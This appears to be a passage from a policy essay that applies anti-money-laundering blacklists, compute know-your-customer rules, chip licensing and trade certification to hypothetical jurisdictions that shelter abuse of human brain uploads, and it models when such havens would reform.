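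Payments this small do not look suspicious by themselves, so the report lists warning signs for banks and payment companies. One is a series of round sums sent to someone in a high-risk country who has no apparent connection to the sender. A man who sends €50 to a friend in Manila would also match that description, so the FATF tells firms to look for several signs together.

In one case, Indonesia's financial intelligence unit examined transfers that a New Zealander had sent to women in Indonesia with labels such as "gift" and "photos and fun". One of the women, who lived in Bali, had received about €10,000 from men in several countries. The payments connected people whom police in any one country might have missed, but the published account mentions no arrest.

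In a Norwegian case, an American child-protection organisation reported a man it suspected of paying for live-streamed abuse in the Philippines. Norwegian police searched his phone and computers and found chats identifying the people who had arranged the abuse. Philippine police then arrested at least five of them and rescued several children. A Norwegian court sentenced the man to 14 years in prison.

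That investigation began with a tip. According to the FATF, investigators detect most live-streamed abuse through intelligence from other countries. The case also depended on the Philippine police. If the abuse had taken place in an uncooperative haven, Norway could still have jailed the customer, but nobody would have rescued the victims. Similarly, payment tracing could reduce the number of customers of a business that sold the torture of uploads without freeing the minds the business already held.

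The report recommends that countries:

- give banks and payment companies the warning signs and encourage them to build these into their monitoring
- consider the harm to victims, not just the sums involved, when they assess their laundering risks
- share information among police, financial intelligence units, banks and technology companies, and tell a bank when its report leads to a case
- build direct relationships with the authorities in the countries where payments start or end
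- suspend suspicious transactions and confiscate offenders' assets

These recommendations do not include listing countries over child exploitation. A country's response to this crime can count in its mutual evaluation if the crime is relevant to the country's risks, but it would be one subject among many.

Some authorities passed on the advice quickly. The day after the report's launch, FIAU's *FATF Publication on Detecting, Disrupting and Investigating Online Child Sexual Exploitation* (2025) directed regulated firms in Malta to the warning signs. The Isle of Man's gambling regulator, the GSC, produced a short guide, *Online Child Sexual Exploitation FATF Report Summary & Factsheet*. The APG, the FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific, told its members they had to follow the money to uncover these crimes.

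A year later, 75% of the countries in a FATF survey had included the crime in their national risk assessments, and a third reported an increase in related suspicious transaction reports, according to Asianet Newsable. The article does not give the number of countries surveyed, and the meeting outcomes published in FATF (2026) do not include these figures. Some countries may have included the crime before 2025.

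More reports do not necessarily protect more children. The American organisation that sent the tip to Norway received nearly 36 million reports of suspected child exploitation in 2023, and five companies accounted for over 91% of them. Many of the reports lacked details that police needed to act, such as who the user was or where he lived.

### When nobody pays

Payment tracing fails if offenders swap material instead of selling it, because there is no payment for a bank to detect. The FATF report excludes offences without a financial motive, but it notes that new material is a "valuable currency" among offenders. In these cases, the police have to rely on other methods, such as undercover work, reports from technology companies, and software that compares files with a database of known material.

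People who abuse uploads could swap them in the same way, trading a copy of one stolen mind for a copy of another. File-matching software, which recognises files by their digital fingerprints, would be less useful here. An upload forms new memories as it runs, so its file would soon stop matching the original. Encryption would also prevent a match.

Laws designed to deal with criminal money can also be used against offenders who made no money from their crimes. In 2023 an Australian court convicted one such man of accessing and possessing more than 6,000 images and videos of child sexual exploitation, and the following year the authorities confiscated his home, worth about $375,000. Australia pursues the assets of such offenders whether or not they acted for profit. The FATF found very few other examples, and the authorities can confiscate assets only after the police have found the offender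 by other means.

### Asking cloud customers who they are

Banks have to identify their customers, and some researchers want companies that rent out computers to do the same. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI hardware, describes how this would work. A cloud company would check a large customer's identity, real owners, key staff, and plans for the machines. Ansari thinks such checks are feasible in the near term because they need engineering work but no fundamental research.

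In Egan and Heim's proposed version, the company would also count the hours each customer's chips ran. It would issue a warning when the total reached a set fraction of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Suppose the threshold is a million chip-hours and the first warning comes at half of that. A host who rented 10,000 chips would trigger it in 50 hours.

A customer could avoid this by dividing the work among several companies. That would be difficult with a single upload, because its simulated neurons have to exchange signals constantly. It would be much easier with stolen copies that don't need to communicate with one another. Their employer could rent machines for a few copies from each of ten companies, and no company would see the whole operation.

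Identifying a customer also does not reveal what they are running. Software can recognise AI training from signals such as power use and network traffic, and in one set of tests it did so with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But researchers have not systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work. They also have no human uploads with which to train it to recognise an emulation, whose signals might resemble those of a climate simulation.

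Governments have little experience with compulsory checks. A US executive order of October 2023 required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, but the government revoked it in January 2025. According to Ansari, the order showed that reporting by cloud companies was practical, though nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be when customers tried to deceive the companies.

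Even imperfect checks could make it harder for a host in a haven to rent computers in Virginia or Frankfurt. He would then have to find a less careful cloud company or buy his own machines.

### Machines the host owns

Ansari points out that cloud companies' records do not cover computers on a user's own premises. If a host keeps 10,000 chips in his own building, the dealer who sold them may have been the last outsider to ask what they were for.

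Governments can restrict sales of advanced chips, as the United States has done with exports of AI chips to China since 2022. But those export controls include no way to verify how a buyer uses the chips, or to detect a buyer in a third country who resells them. A host country might also be able to combine many weaker chips that the rules do not cover.

Foreign governments could look for a secret data centre's waste heat in infrared images. This might help them find the building, but it would not show whether the computers inside were running uploads or forecasting the weather.

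A new kind of chip might solve part of this problem. Ansari describes a design by Petrie in which thousands of tiny circuits on the chip control an allowance that shrinks as the chip works. Once the allowance runs out, the chip needs a new licence to keep working. If the issuer refused to renew licences in a haven, chips sold there years earlier would stop working. Such a refusal could constrain a private individual, and perhaps a security service that could not make its own chips or defeat the lock.

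These chips do not exist yet. Ansari cites an estimate that leading manufacturers would need 18 months to four years to develop the controls, and the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. Chips sold before then would have no lock. The scheme also depends on a few companies continuing to dominate chip manufacturing, which Ansari warns may not last long.

Switching off a host's chips could harm the people it was meant to help. An upload that loses its machine survives only if someone has saved a recent copy, and a host who runs short of computing power might delete some of his victims. Refusing to sell him more chips is safer because it leaves the existing copies running and limits how many new ones he can add.

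### The International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) is the most developed proposal for applying the FATF's approach to computing. It addresses AI, not uploads, and aims to stop companies from developing or using dangerous systems in the countries with the weakest rules. It recommends jurisdictional certification, in which an international body certifies countries instead of companies, and member countries restrict trade with uncertified ones.

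The proposed system would work like this:

1. States set up an International AI Organization, which develops minimum standards with national regulators, companies and outside experts.
2. Each country puts the standards into its own law and has a regulator enforce them.
3. The organization checks both the law and the regulator's ability to enforce it. It would probably grade results too, much as the FATF does with its 11 outcomes.
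4. Certified countries ban imports of AI products from uncertified ones, and of other goods whose supply chains use AI from those countries.
5. They can also ban exports of specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries.

The FATF treats a country as acceptable until the country is listed, which can take almost three years. Under certification, a country would be shut out until it had shown that it met the standards. A new haven could trade freely while assessors wrote their report only if it had already obtained a certificate and then stopped enforcing the rules.

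One suggested standard would require a licence for any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Operators would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse service to unlicensed AI companies. This rule would suit uploads well, because it would cover machines that a host owned or rented. Another suggested standard would require a licence to develop or deploy a model that used more than a trillion trillion calculations. That would be less useful, since hosts could copy and run an upload without training anything.

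Small countries could ask the organization to monitor companies for them, so that a poor island with one data centre would not need its own technical agency. Elsewhere, national regulators would do the inspections, partly to protect companies' trade secrets from foreign rivals. The risk of theft would also be a reason to limit inspectors' access to uploads, since an inspector who could open someone's brain file might be able to steal it. But national inspections would achieve little in a haven whose regulator was protecting the hosts.

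The proposal covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems that a government builds under its own direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. A treaty on uploads would need a different definition, because this one would exempt a security service that tortured a dissident's upload.

Import bans would also be difficult to enforce against employers of stolen copies. Trager and colleagues compare their system to civil aviation, where the United States can bar a country's airlines if that country fails to meet international safety standards. But software, unlike an aircraft, isn't registered in a country, and its origin is easy to hide. A haven company could sell its code to a firm in Dublin, which could resell it to a German carmaker as its own work. Certifiers of sustainable timber deal with a similar problem by tracking wood through every seller. Buyers of software would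 need comparable records, and dishonest sellers would try to forge them.

The ban would still put some pressure on the haven's government. Because it would apply to the whole country, an honest translation company there would lose foreign sales, as would companies that employ stolen copies. Like the bankers in Morse's case studies, the honest company's owners would have a reason to lobby for reform.

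### Making enforcement a condition

Suppose ten certified countries buy AI products from a haven, and a ban would cost each country $50 million a year. All ten want the haven to reform, but each would prefer the other nine to bear the cost. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and if all ten wait for someone else to act, nobody enforces the ban.

Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that have written the trade bans into their own law. A country that kept buying from the haven would lose its certificate, and the other nine would have to stop buying from it. If it sold them $2 billion of AI products a year, breaking the ban to save $50 million would no longer make sense. The bans would also apply by default, so a government that wanted to spare the haven would have to persuade the others to change the rules.

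The FATF has a much weaker version of this, because a country that cannot impose countermeasures gets only one bad rating, on Recommendation 19.

The rule works only if the organization is willing to take certificates away. If Japan, for example, kept trading with a haven, the organization would have to decertify it, and every other member would then have to restrict trade with one of the world's largest economies. The organization's board might prefer to overlook the breach, much as the EU's member states blocked the listing of Saudi Arabia in 2019. The rule makes it easier for members to act against a small haven, but it would still be hard to enforce against a powerful country.

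It could also make a crisis worse. If a few large markets left, the remaining members would have to cut trade with them or abandon the rule. Trager and colleagues admit that such departures could reduce the system to a weaker form, in which members only ask one another to impose bans, "if it survived at all". They also expect the strict version to be harder to launch, and suggest a small group of countries might start first. But a small group's ban would threaten less trade, so outsiders would have less reason to join.

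### Objections under trade law

A ban on products from uncertified countries could break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which generally forbid members to discriminate between similar products from different member countries. Trager and colleagues argue that the bans they propose would probably be legal. WTO rules allow measures that are necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not arbitrary or disguised protection for domestic industry. A separate exception covers a country's essential security interests.

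These arguments suit dangerous AI better than uploads. An AI system that helps someone design a biological weapon could threaten people in the importing country. A spreadsheet program written by a tortured upload would be as safe to use as any other, so the objection would be to how the company made it. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions can "arguably" cover production methods. A haven could also argue that an upload has no life or health in the sense those words had when the treaty was written in the 1940s.

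Two other exceptions in the trade agreement might fit better. One allows restrictions on goods made by prison labour, which resembles the work of captive copies. The other allows measures necessary to protect public morals. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the EU could restrict seal products on moral grounds because of public concern about cruelty to seals, although it found fault with how the EU applied the rules. The ruling did not depend on whether seals are persons, and it is a useful precedent for a ban based on suffering abroad.

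Countries would still have to show that the ban was necessary. A WTO panel would consider how important the ban's purpose was, how much the ban contributed to it, how severely it restricted trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. The haven's best argument would probably be that other countries should ban only the companies that used stolen copies, not every software firm within its borders. Those countries could reply that outsiders cannot tell which companies are guilty when the haven's government refuses to inspect any of them.

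An agreed international standard would help countries defend a ban, because the WTO's rules on technical barriers to trade favour measures based on such standards. But Trager and colleagues are defending their own proposal, and they acknowledge that WTO panels have not always applied the test consistently. The result would depend heavily on how countries wrote the ban.

### Progress since 2023

Trager and colleagues wanted governments to begin negotiations at a global summit and agree on the structure of the system within six months. In April 2026 Ansari still described international proposals for governing computing as conceptual or in early negotiation. Ansari was assessing the whole field rather than this proposal, but the assessment suggests that states were not yet certifying one another and banning AI imports from uncertified countries.

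American chip controls resemble the proposed export bans, except that the United States chooses the targets itself and no international body certifies them. National rules would also have to develop further before anyone could certify them. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on companies to report their own computing figures and had no independent technical way to check them.

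## Whether a haven would give in

A government that profits from hosts would have to weigh that profit against the cost of a listing. In a simple model, the government acts against hosts when qL is greater than H + K:

- q is the chance that other states will list the country if it does nothing.
- L is the income the country loses in each year on the list.
- H is the yearly income it would lose by driving the hosts out.
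- K is the yearly cost of enforcing the new rules.

Only the value of L is based on evidence, which comes from money-laundering lists. The values of q, H and K are assumptions. The model also assumes that governments have already made banks liable for payments connected with the abuse of uploads, because without that liability L could be close to zero.

### A country with a $20 billion economy

Lagarda and Verastegui estimated in 2026 that inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP when a country is listed. For a country that produces $5 billion a quarter, that is $65 million to $130 million a quarter, or $260 million to $520 million over a full year on the list. Extending the fall to a full year is another assumption, because they measured it over windows of up to three quarters on either side of a listing.

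A figure near the middle is $400 million in lost inflows. Only part of that is lost income, meaning the wages and profits the money would have produced. If a quarter of the inflows would have become income, L is $100 million a year. If the government sees an even chance of a listing, qL is $50 million a year.

Enforcement would use up some of that $50 million. *Ten arguments for digital minds governance* points out that a state has the capacity to protect only so many digital minds, so the cost of enforcement should rise with the number of uploads. If inspecting and protecting each upload costs $10,000 a year, 2,000 uploads cost $20 million. The government should then give in if driving the hosts out would cost less than the remaining $30 million.

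Suppose the hosts rent a data centre with 10,000 AI chips at $2 per chip per hour, or about $175 million a year. Most of that goes abroad to pay for equipment and reward foreign owners, but a fifth, $35 million, stays in the country as wages, taxes and electricity bills. That is slightly more than $30 million, so the government would refuse to act. (On the earlier memory estimate, 10,000 chips would hold about one upload, so this example assumes much more efficient software.)

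But the data centre is still there after the hosts are driven out. If lawful AI companies would rent the same machines for $1.50 an hour, the country loses only the other 50 cents. A fifth of that is about $9 million a year, which is a small enough loss that the government gives in. Liechtenstein's reforms after 2000 were probably bearable for a similar reason, since most of the companies based there stayed.

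### Changing the assumptions

Each row below changes one part of the middle case. The last column names a country that faces similar pressures, though its economy may be larger or smaller.

| Case | qL | K | Most that H can be before the government refuses | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | $50m | $20m | $30m | Botswana |
| Listing almost certain (q = 0.9) | $90m | $20m | $70m | Mongolia |
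| Heavy loss (inflows down 2.6%, half becomes lost income) | $130m | $20m | $110m | Pakistan |
| Light loss (inflows down 1.3%, a tenth becomes lost income) | $13m | $20m | Refuses even if H is zero | North Korea |
| Powerful friends (q = 0.1) | $10m | $20m | Refuses even if H is zero | Russia |
| Costly enforcement (K = $60m) | $50m | $60m | Refuses even if H is zero | Haiti |

The result depends heavily on what share of the lost inflows becomes lost income, and nobody has measured that share for listed countries. If inflows fall by $400 million, the government's limit for H is zero with a share of a tenth and $80 million with a share of a half.

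The total loss could also be larger than the fall in inflows. Lagarda and Verastegui found that capital leaving a country rose by about 1.8% of quarterly GDP around a listing, although this result was less stable across their methods. Capital inflows fell by about 2.6% in countries that trade heavily and 2.1% in those that trade less. A haven that sold most of its computing abroad would probably be in the first group.

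Mongolia, Botswana and Jamaica had economies of roughly this size, or a little smaller, when the FATF listed them. Mongolia was on the list for one year from October 2019, Botswana for three years from October 2018, and Jamaica for more than four years from February 2020. None of them was famous for an industry that depended on weak controls, so H was presumably low. The differences in their time on the list probably depended more on how quickly each government could write laws and train staff.

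Haiti has been on the list since June 2021. As a country, it has little to gain from weak controls, but armed gangs control much of the capital, and a government that cannot police its capital could hardly inspect a data centre. A larger penalty would make Haiti poorer without making enforcement possible.

Nauru had the opposite problem. It could close its shell banks at little expense, but it would lose licence fees that it badly needed. It gave in when the United States threatened it under Section 311, which made L much larger.

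### Bribes and pretended reforms

The model treats a country as if one person received all the income and paid all the costs. Suppose instead that an interior minister's family collects $5 million a year in bribes from hosts, and that a dollar lost by his country's importers matters to him as much as losing ten cents himself. The importers' expected loss of $50 million then matters to him about as much as the bribes, before counting the cost of enforcement. Lobbying by bankers could make him take the importers' losses more seriously. Other states could also freeze his family's foreign accounts, which would hurt him without harming the importers.

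A government can also pass a law and not enforce it against the hosts. Suppose this costs $3 million a year, while real reform costs $29 million ($9 million in lost income and $20 million in enforcement). If assessors spot the pretence 40% of the time, the expected loss from listing falls from $50 million to $20 million. Pretending then costs $23 million, which is less than real reform. Assessors would have to catch just over half of such governments to make real reform cheaper. Cambodia's removal from the grey list while its scam compounds stayed open suggests that catching that many could be difficult.

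Once a country is on the list, its government compares the cost of reform with what removal would bring back. Inflows recovered only 40% to 70% of their losses at removal. If income recovers at the same rate, removal is worth $40 million to $70 million a year, and the government would give up at most $20 million to $50 million of income from hosts to get it. Before the listing, a government that thought a listing was 90% likely would have given up to $70 million. A convincing threat could therefore be more effective than the listing itself, although some of the remaining losses may be recovered later.

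### The European Union's fishing cards

The EU lists countries over illegal fishing, which gives some idea of what import restrictions could add to L. Countries that export fish to the EU must certify that the catch was legal. If a country's controls are weak, the EU can give it a yellow card, a formal warning. A red card bans its fish.

*Economic impacts of the European Union carding system on global fish trade* estimated the effect with gravity models, which predict trade between two countries from factors such as their size and the distance between them. Fishery exports to the EU fell by an average of 23% after a yellow card and 83% after a red one, about as much as if the EU had imposed tariffs of 5% and 43%. *Effects of the EU's Carding System for IUU Fishing*, which used data on 26 carded countries from 2004 to 2020, also found a significant fall in trade. (IUU stands for illegal, unreported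 and unregulated.)

A yellow card doesn't impose a ban, so the 23% fall resembles the market's reaction to grey-listing. Buyers may look for another supplier before a ban is imposed. The red card's larger effect shows that a compulsory measure can do more.

Suppose the haven in the model also sells $200 million of software a year to the countries that list it. If a ban cut those sales by 83%, it would lose $166 million. Assuming, as before, that a quarter of this becomes lost income, L rises from $100 million to about $141 million, and the government would give up $51 million from hosts instead of $30 million. This estimate is probably optimistic, because software is easier to relabel than tuna.

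Many governments did reform. *The carding process*, a page from the EU IUU Fishing Coalition, counts 14 countries that reformed and came off the list, and six that received red cards. The coalition is a group of environmental organisations that supports the scheme, and its figures measure whether governments satisfied the EU, not how much illegal fishing stopped.

Some of the trade also appears to have changed route. EU IUU Coalition (2018) reported that Italy's imports increased after the EU carded more than half of the countries in its analysis, particularly for swordfish and tuna. The group suspected that uneven checks between EU members were letting illegal fish in. All EU members apply the same regulation, whereas a treaty on uploads would have to bind governments with much less in common.

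### If the hosts move

The 2009 campaign against tax havens shows how a haven's government can give in while the haven's customers carry on elsewhere. That April, the G20 threatened sanctions against havens that refused to share bank information with other countries' tax authorities. Each haven had to sign at least 12 treaties. All of them agreed within five days, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300.

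In *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, Johannesen and Zucman (2014) examined what happened to the money, using confidential records of bank deposits in 13 major havens from late 2003 to mid-2011. The records were broken down by the depositors' countries, so they showed, for instance, how much French residents held in Switzerland before and after the two countries signed a treaty.

A treaty between a haven and a depositor's country reduced deposits from that country in the haven by about 11%. Most of the money that left went to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country, and two years after the campaign began, the total held in havens was unchanged. In a secretly recorded conversation, the adviser to one of France's richest people suggested moving her undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay. She brought the money back to France only after the recordings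 became public.

The havens had met the G20's demands, but those demands were too weak. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens, and those treaties did nothing to help France or Germany collect tax. To request information under a treaty, a government also had to name a taxpayer it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made only 894 requests under its tax treaties between 2006 and 2010, while a single Swiss bank admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

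The 11% may understate the effect. Some depositors hid behind shell companies in places such as Panama, so their money was not recorded under their own countries. Johannesen and Zucman found signs that these depositors may have reacted strongly to the treaties. But their results contain little evidence that the campaign reduced the total amount of hidden money.

Relocation would also make each remaining haven harder to persuade. Suppose ten countries like the one in the model would each lose $9 million a year by driving out their hosts. All ten would give in if they acted independently. But if nine give in first and their hosts all move to the tenth, its income from hosts rises to $90 million a year. It would then refuse even if listing were certain, because L minus K is only $80 million.

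Johannesen and Zucman favour a single agreement among many countries over a series of separate treaties. If all ten havens had to close on the same day, none could profit by waiting for the others. But the tenth would be hard to persuade, because its reward for staying out grows with every country that joins.

The need for hardware might slow relocation more than treaties do. A bank can move a deposit by changing two ledgers, but if the hosts in nine havens moved to a tenth, they would need 90,000 more chips there and the electricity to run them. Chip exporters could notice an order that large and refuse it. Other states could also concentrate their inspectors, export controls and import bans on the tenth haven, since it would be the only target left. These obstacles would do little to stop a host who needed only a few machines.

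Some individual hosts may also be hard to deter. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that groups of minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a common goal could spread across several countries and survive action by any one government. A criminal group might copy one fanatically loyal member a thousand times, and none of the copies would be much afraid of prison. Bostrom and Shulman think penalties might have to target the group's goals or whoever created it.

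### Two years on the list, 2,000 years for the victim

An upload running a thousand times faster than a human brain would experience 2,000 years while its host country spent two years on the list. Grey-listing also takes almost three years to begin, which would add nearly 3,000 more. Even the ten days in which ABLV collapsed would be about 27 years for the upload. If police raided a data centre the day after a tip, the upload would have waited almost three years.

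Speed does not necessarily increase the total amount of abuse, though. Running one upload a thousand times faster might take about as much computing power as running a thousand copies at normal speed. On Bostrom and Shulman's assumptions, both would produce 2,000 years of experience in two calendar years. The single upload would live through all 2,000 years, while each of the thousand copies would live through two. In both cases, limiting the number of chips in a haven would limit the harm while the lists caught up.

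No diplomatic procedure is likely to rescue an upload at these speeds. A list could still be useful if it persuaded governments never to let such hosts in, and the five-day response in 2009 suggests governments can decide quickly when the threat is serious. But the governments in 2009 were only promising to sign treaties, which is much easier than raiding data centres.

The FATF's timetable would also let havens profit from delay. A government could admit hosts, collect $9 million a year for almost three years, and expel them just before the observation period ended. It would have made about $26 million without appearing on the list. A minister who expected to leave office within two years would have even less reason to act, because his successor would face the listing.

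One remedy would be a minimum period on the list for any country that had knowingly sheltered hosts, even if it later reformed. In the model, a year on the list costs $100 million, so the profits from waiting would no longer be worth the risk. However, a government that knew it would be listed anyway might keep the hosts longer. Shortening the period for governments that acted early would preserve some of the incentive to reform. Certification, which shuts countries out until they meet the standard, would avoid more of the delay if enough countries agreed to it.

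### Uploads that need the payments

A listing could also harm uploads who are not being abused. Suppose a retired nurse's upload lives lawfully in a data centre in a listed country, and her daughter in Toronto pays the host $1,000 a month. After the listing, the daughter's bank holds a payment for six weeks while it asks for documents. The host's contract allows it to switch off any upload whose bill is 30 days late. If the host does so, the nurse loses time with her family if it has saved a recent copy of her, but dies if it deletes her file.

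The FATF evidence gives some reason to expect this problem. Lagarda and Verastegui found that listing reduced money coming into a country more consistently than money leaving it, and the nurse depends on money coming in. The range of foreign counterparties sending bank payments also narrowed after a listing and only partly recovered around the time the country was removed from the list.

Humanitarian aid provides a partial model for an exemption. In December 2022 the UN Security Council agreed that its asset freezes would not apply to payments needed for humanitarian assistance. But grey-listing does not freeze or forbid anything, so there is no prohibition to lift. A bank delays the nurse's payment because it is afraid of a fine. Regulators would have to promise not to penalise banks for upkeep payments that met certain conditions, for example:

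- the upload appears on an independent registry, with a valid consent record
- the payment is no larger than the normal cost of running one upload
- inspectors have visited the host within the past year

A criminal host might still disguise a customer's fee as upkeep. The limit on payments would reduce what he could collect, but he could collect more by registering imaginary uploads. Inspectors would therefore have to check that the registered uploads existed, which might be impossible in a country that refused to let them in.

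For those countries, evacuation might be better than an exemption. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving from one computer to another can count as survival, and that it need not be wrong if the upload consents. Other states could offer to host lawful uploads before imposing restrictions. The nurse could leave within a few days if the connection were fast enough to transfer her file, while most people in a sanctioned country could not leave that quickly.

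An upload could leave only if her host let her go, and the host might keep a copy. The haven's government could also threaten to cut off power to lawful uploads if anyone blacklisted the haven. States that had not already arranged safe places for those uploads might reasonably hesitate to blacklist it.

### When a powerful state is the host

Both q and L are lower for a powerful state. Its allies can block a listing, as Russia's experience suggests, and rich countries seem to lose less from one. If the country in the model were rich and its inflows fell by only the 1.2% of quarterly GDP that Lagarda and Verastegui estimated for advanced economies, the income it would give up to avoid a listing would drop from $30 million to $10 million.

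A haven might also gain far more from hosting than rental income. Bostrom and Shulman observe that an attacker who hacks a country's digital minds can take over their work, whereas killing a population destroys what it produces. A state that stole a rival's best engineers as uploads might treat them as a military asset. A security service that wanted to interrogate uploaded dissidents would have no commercial income to compare with L.

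A powerful state could also protect a smaller haven by covering its losses. If the haven expected to lose $50 million from a listing, a patron that wanted private access to the uploads could offer $50 million a year in aid. The listing would then put no financial pressure on the haven, although it would make the arrangement expensive for the patron.

The 2009 campaign is some evidence that rich, well-connected havens can be made to act. Switzerland, one of the world's leading centres of bank secrecy, agreed that August to share information with France. But it was facing the G20 countries together and defending depositors' privacy, not its own spies. If one of the largest economies hosted the abuse itself, the others would have to accept heavy losses to punish it. Writing trade bans into law would make it harder for the other countries to back out, but they could still decline to join the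 scheme.

A blacklist that only worked on weaker countries would be unfair, but it could still protect people. A great power that uses uploads for interrogation may have no interest in admitting private businesses that sell torture. Closing the small havens would therefore leave those businesses with fewer places to operate, though it wouldn't help the dissidents whom the great power interrogates.

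### Less abuse, or none

How much this protected uploads would depend on what hosts did after their governments gave in. Suppose ten havens each have 10,000 chips running stolen uploads, and nine of them close. If every host moves to the tenth and finds the same number of chips there, 100,000 chips will still be running stolen uploads, even though nine governments have complied. If half of the computing power from the nine closed havens never restarts, the total falls to 55,000 chips.

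That would be a major achievement if suffering rises with computing, as Bostrom and Shulman's assumptions imply. It could be worth considerable economic losses, and nobody should reject a list merely because some hosts would survive it. But someone whose brain file was still running would not benefit from the overall reduction. Hosts that kept their files could also restore the lost copies whenever they found more chips.

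States that wanted to eliminate the abuse would have to find and delete every stolen file, including backups on machines that were switched off. A listed government could help by searching the data centres in its own territory, but it could not recover files that the hosts had already sent abroad.
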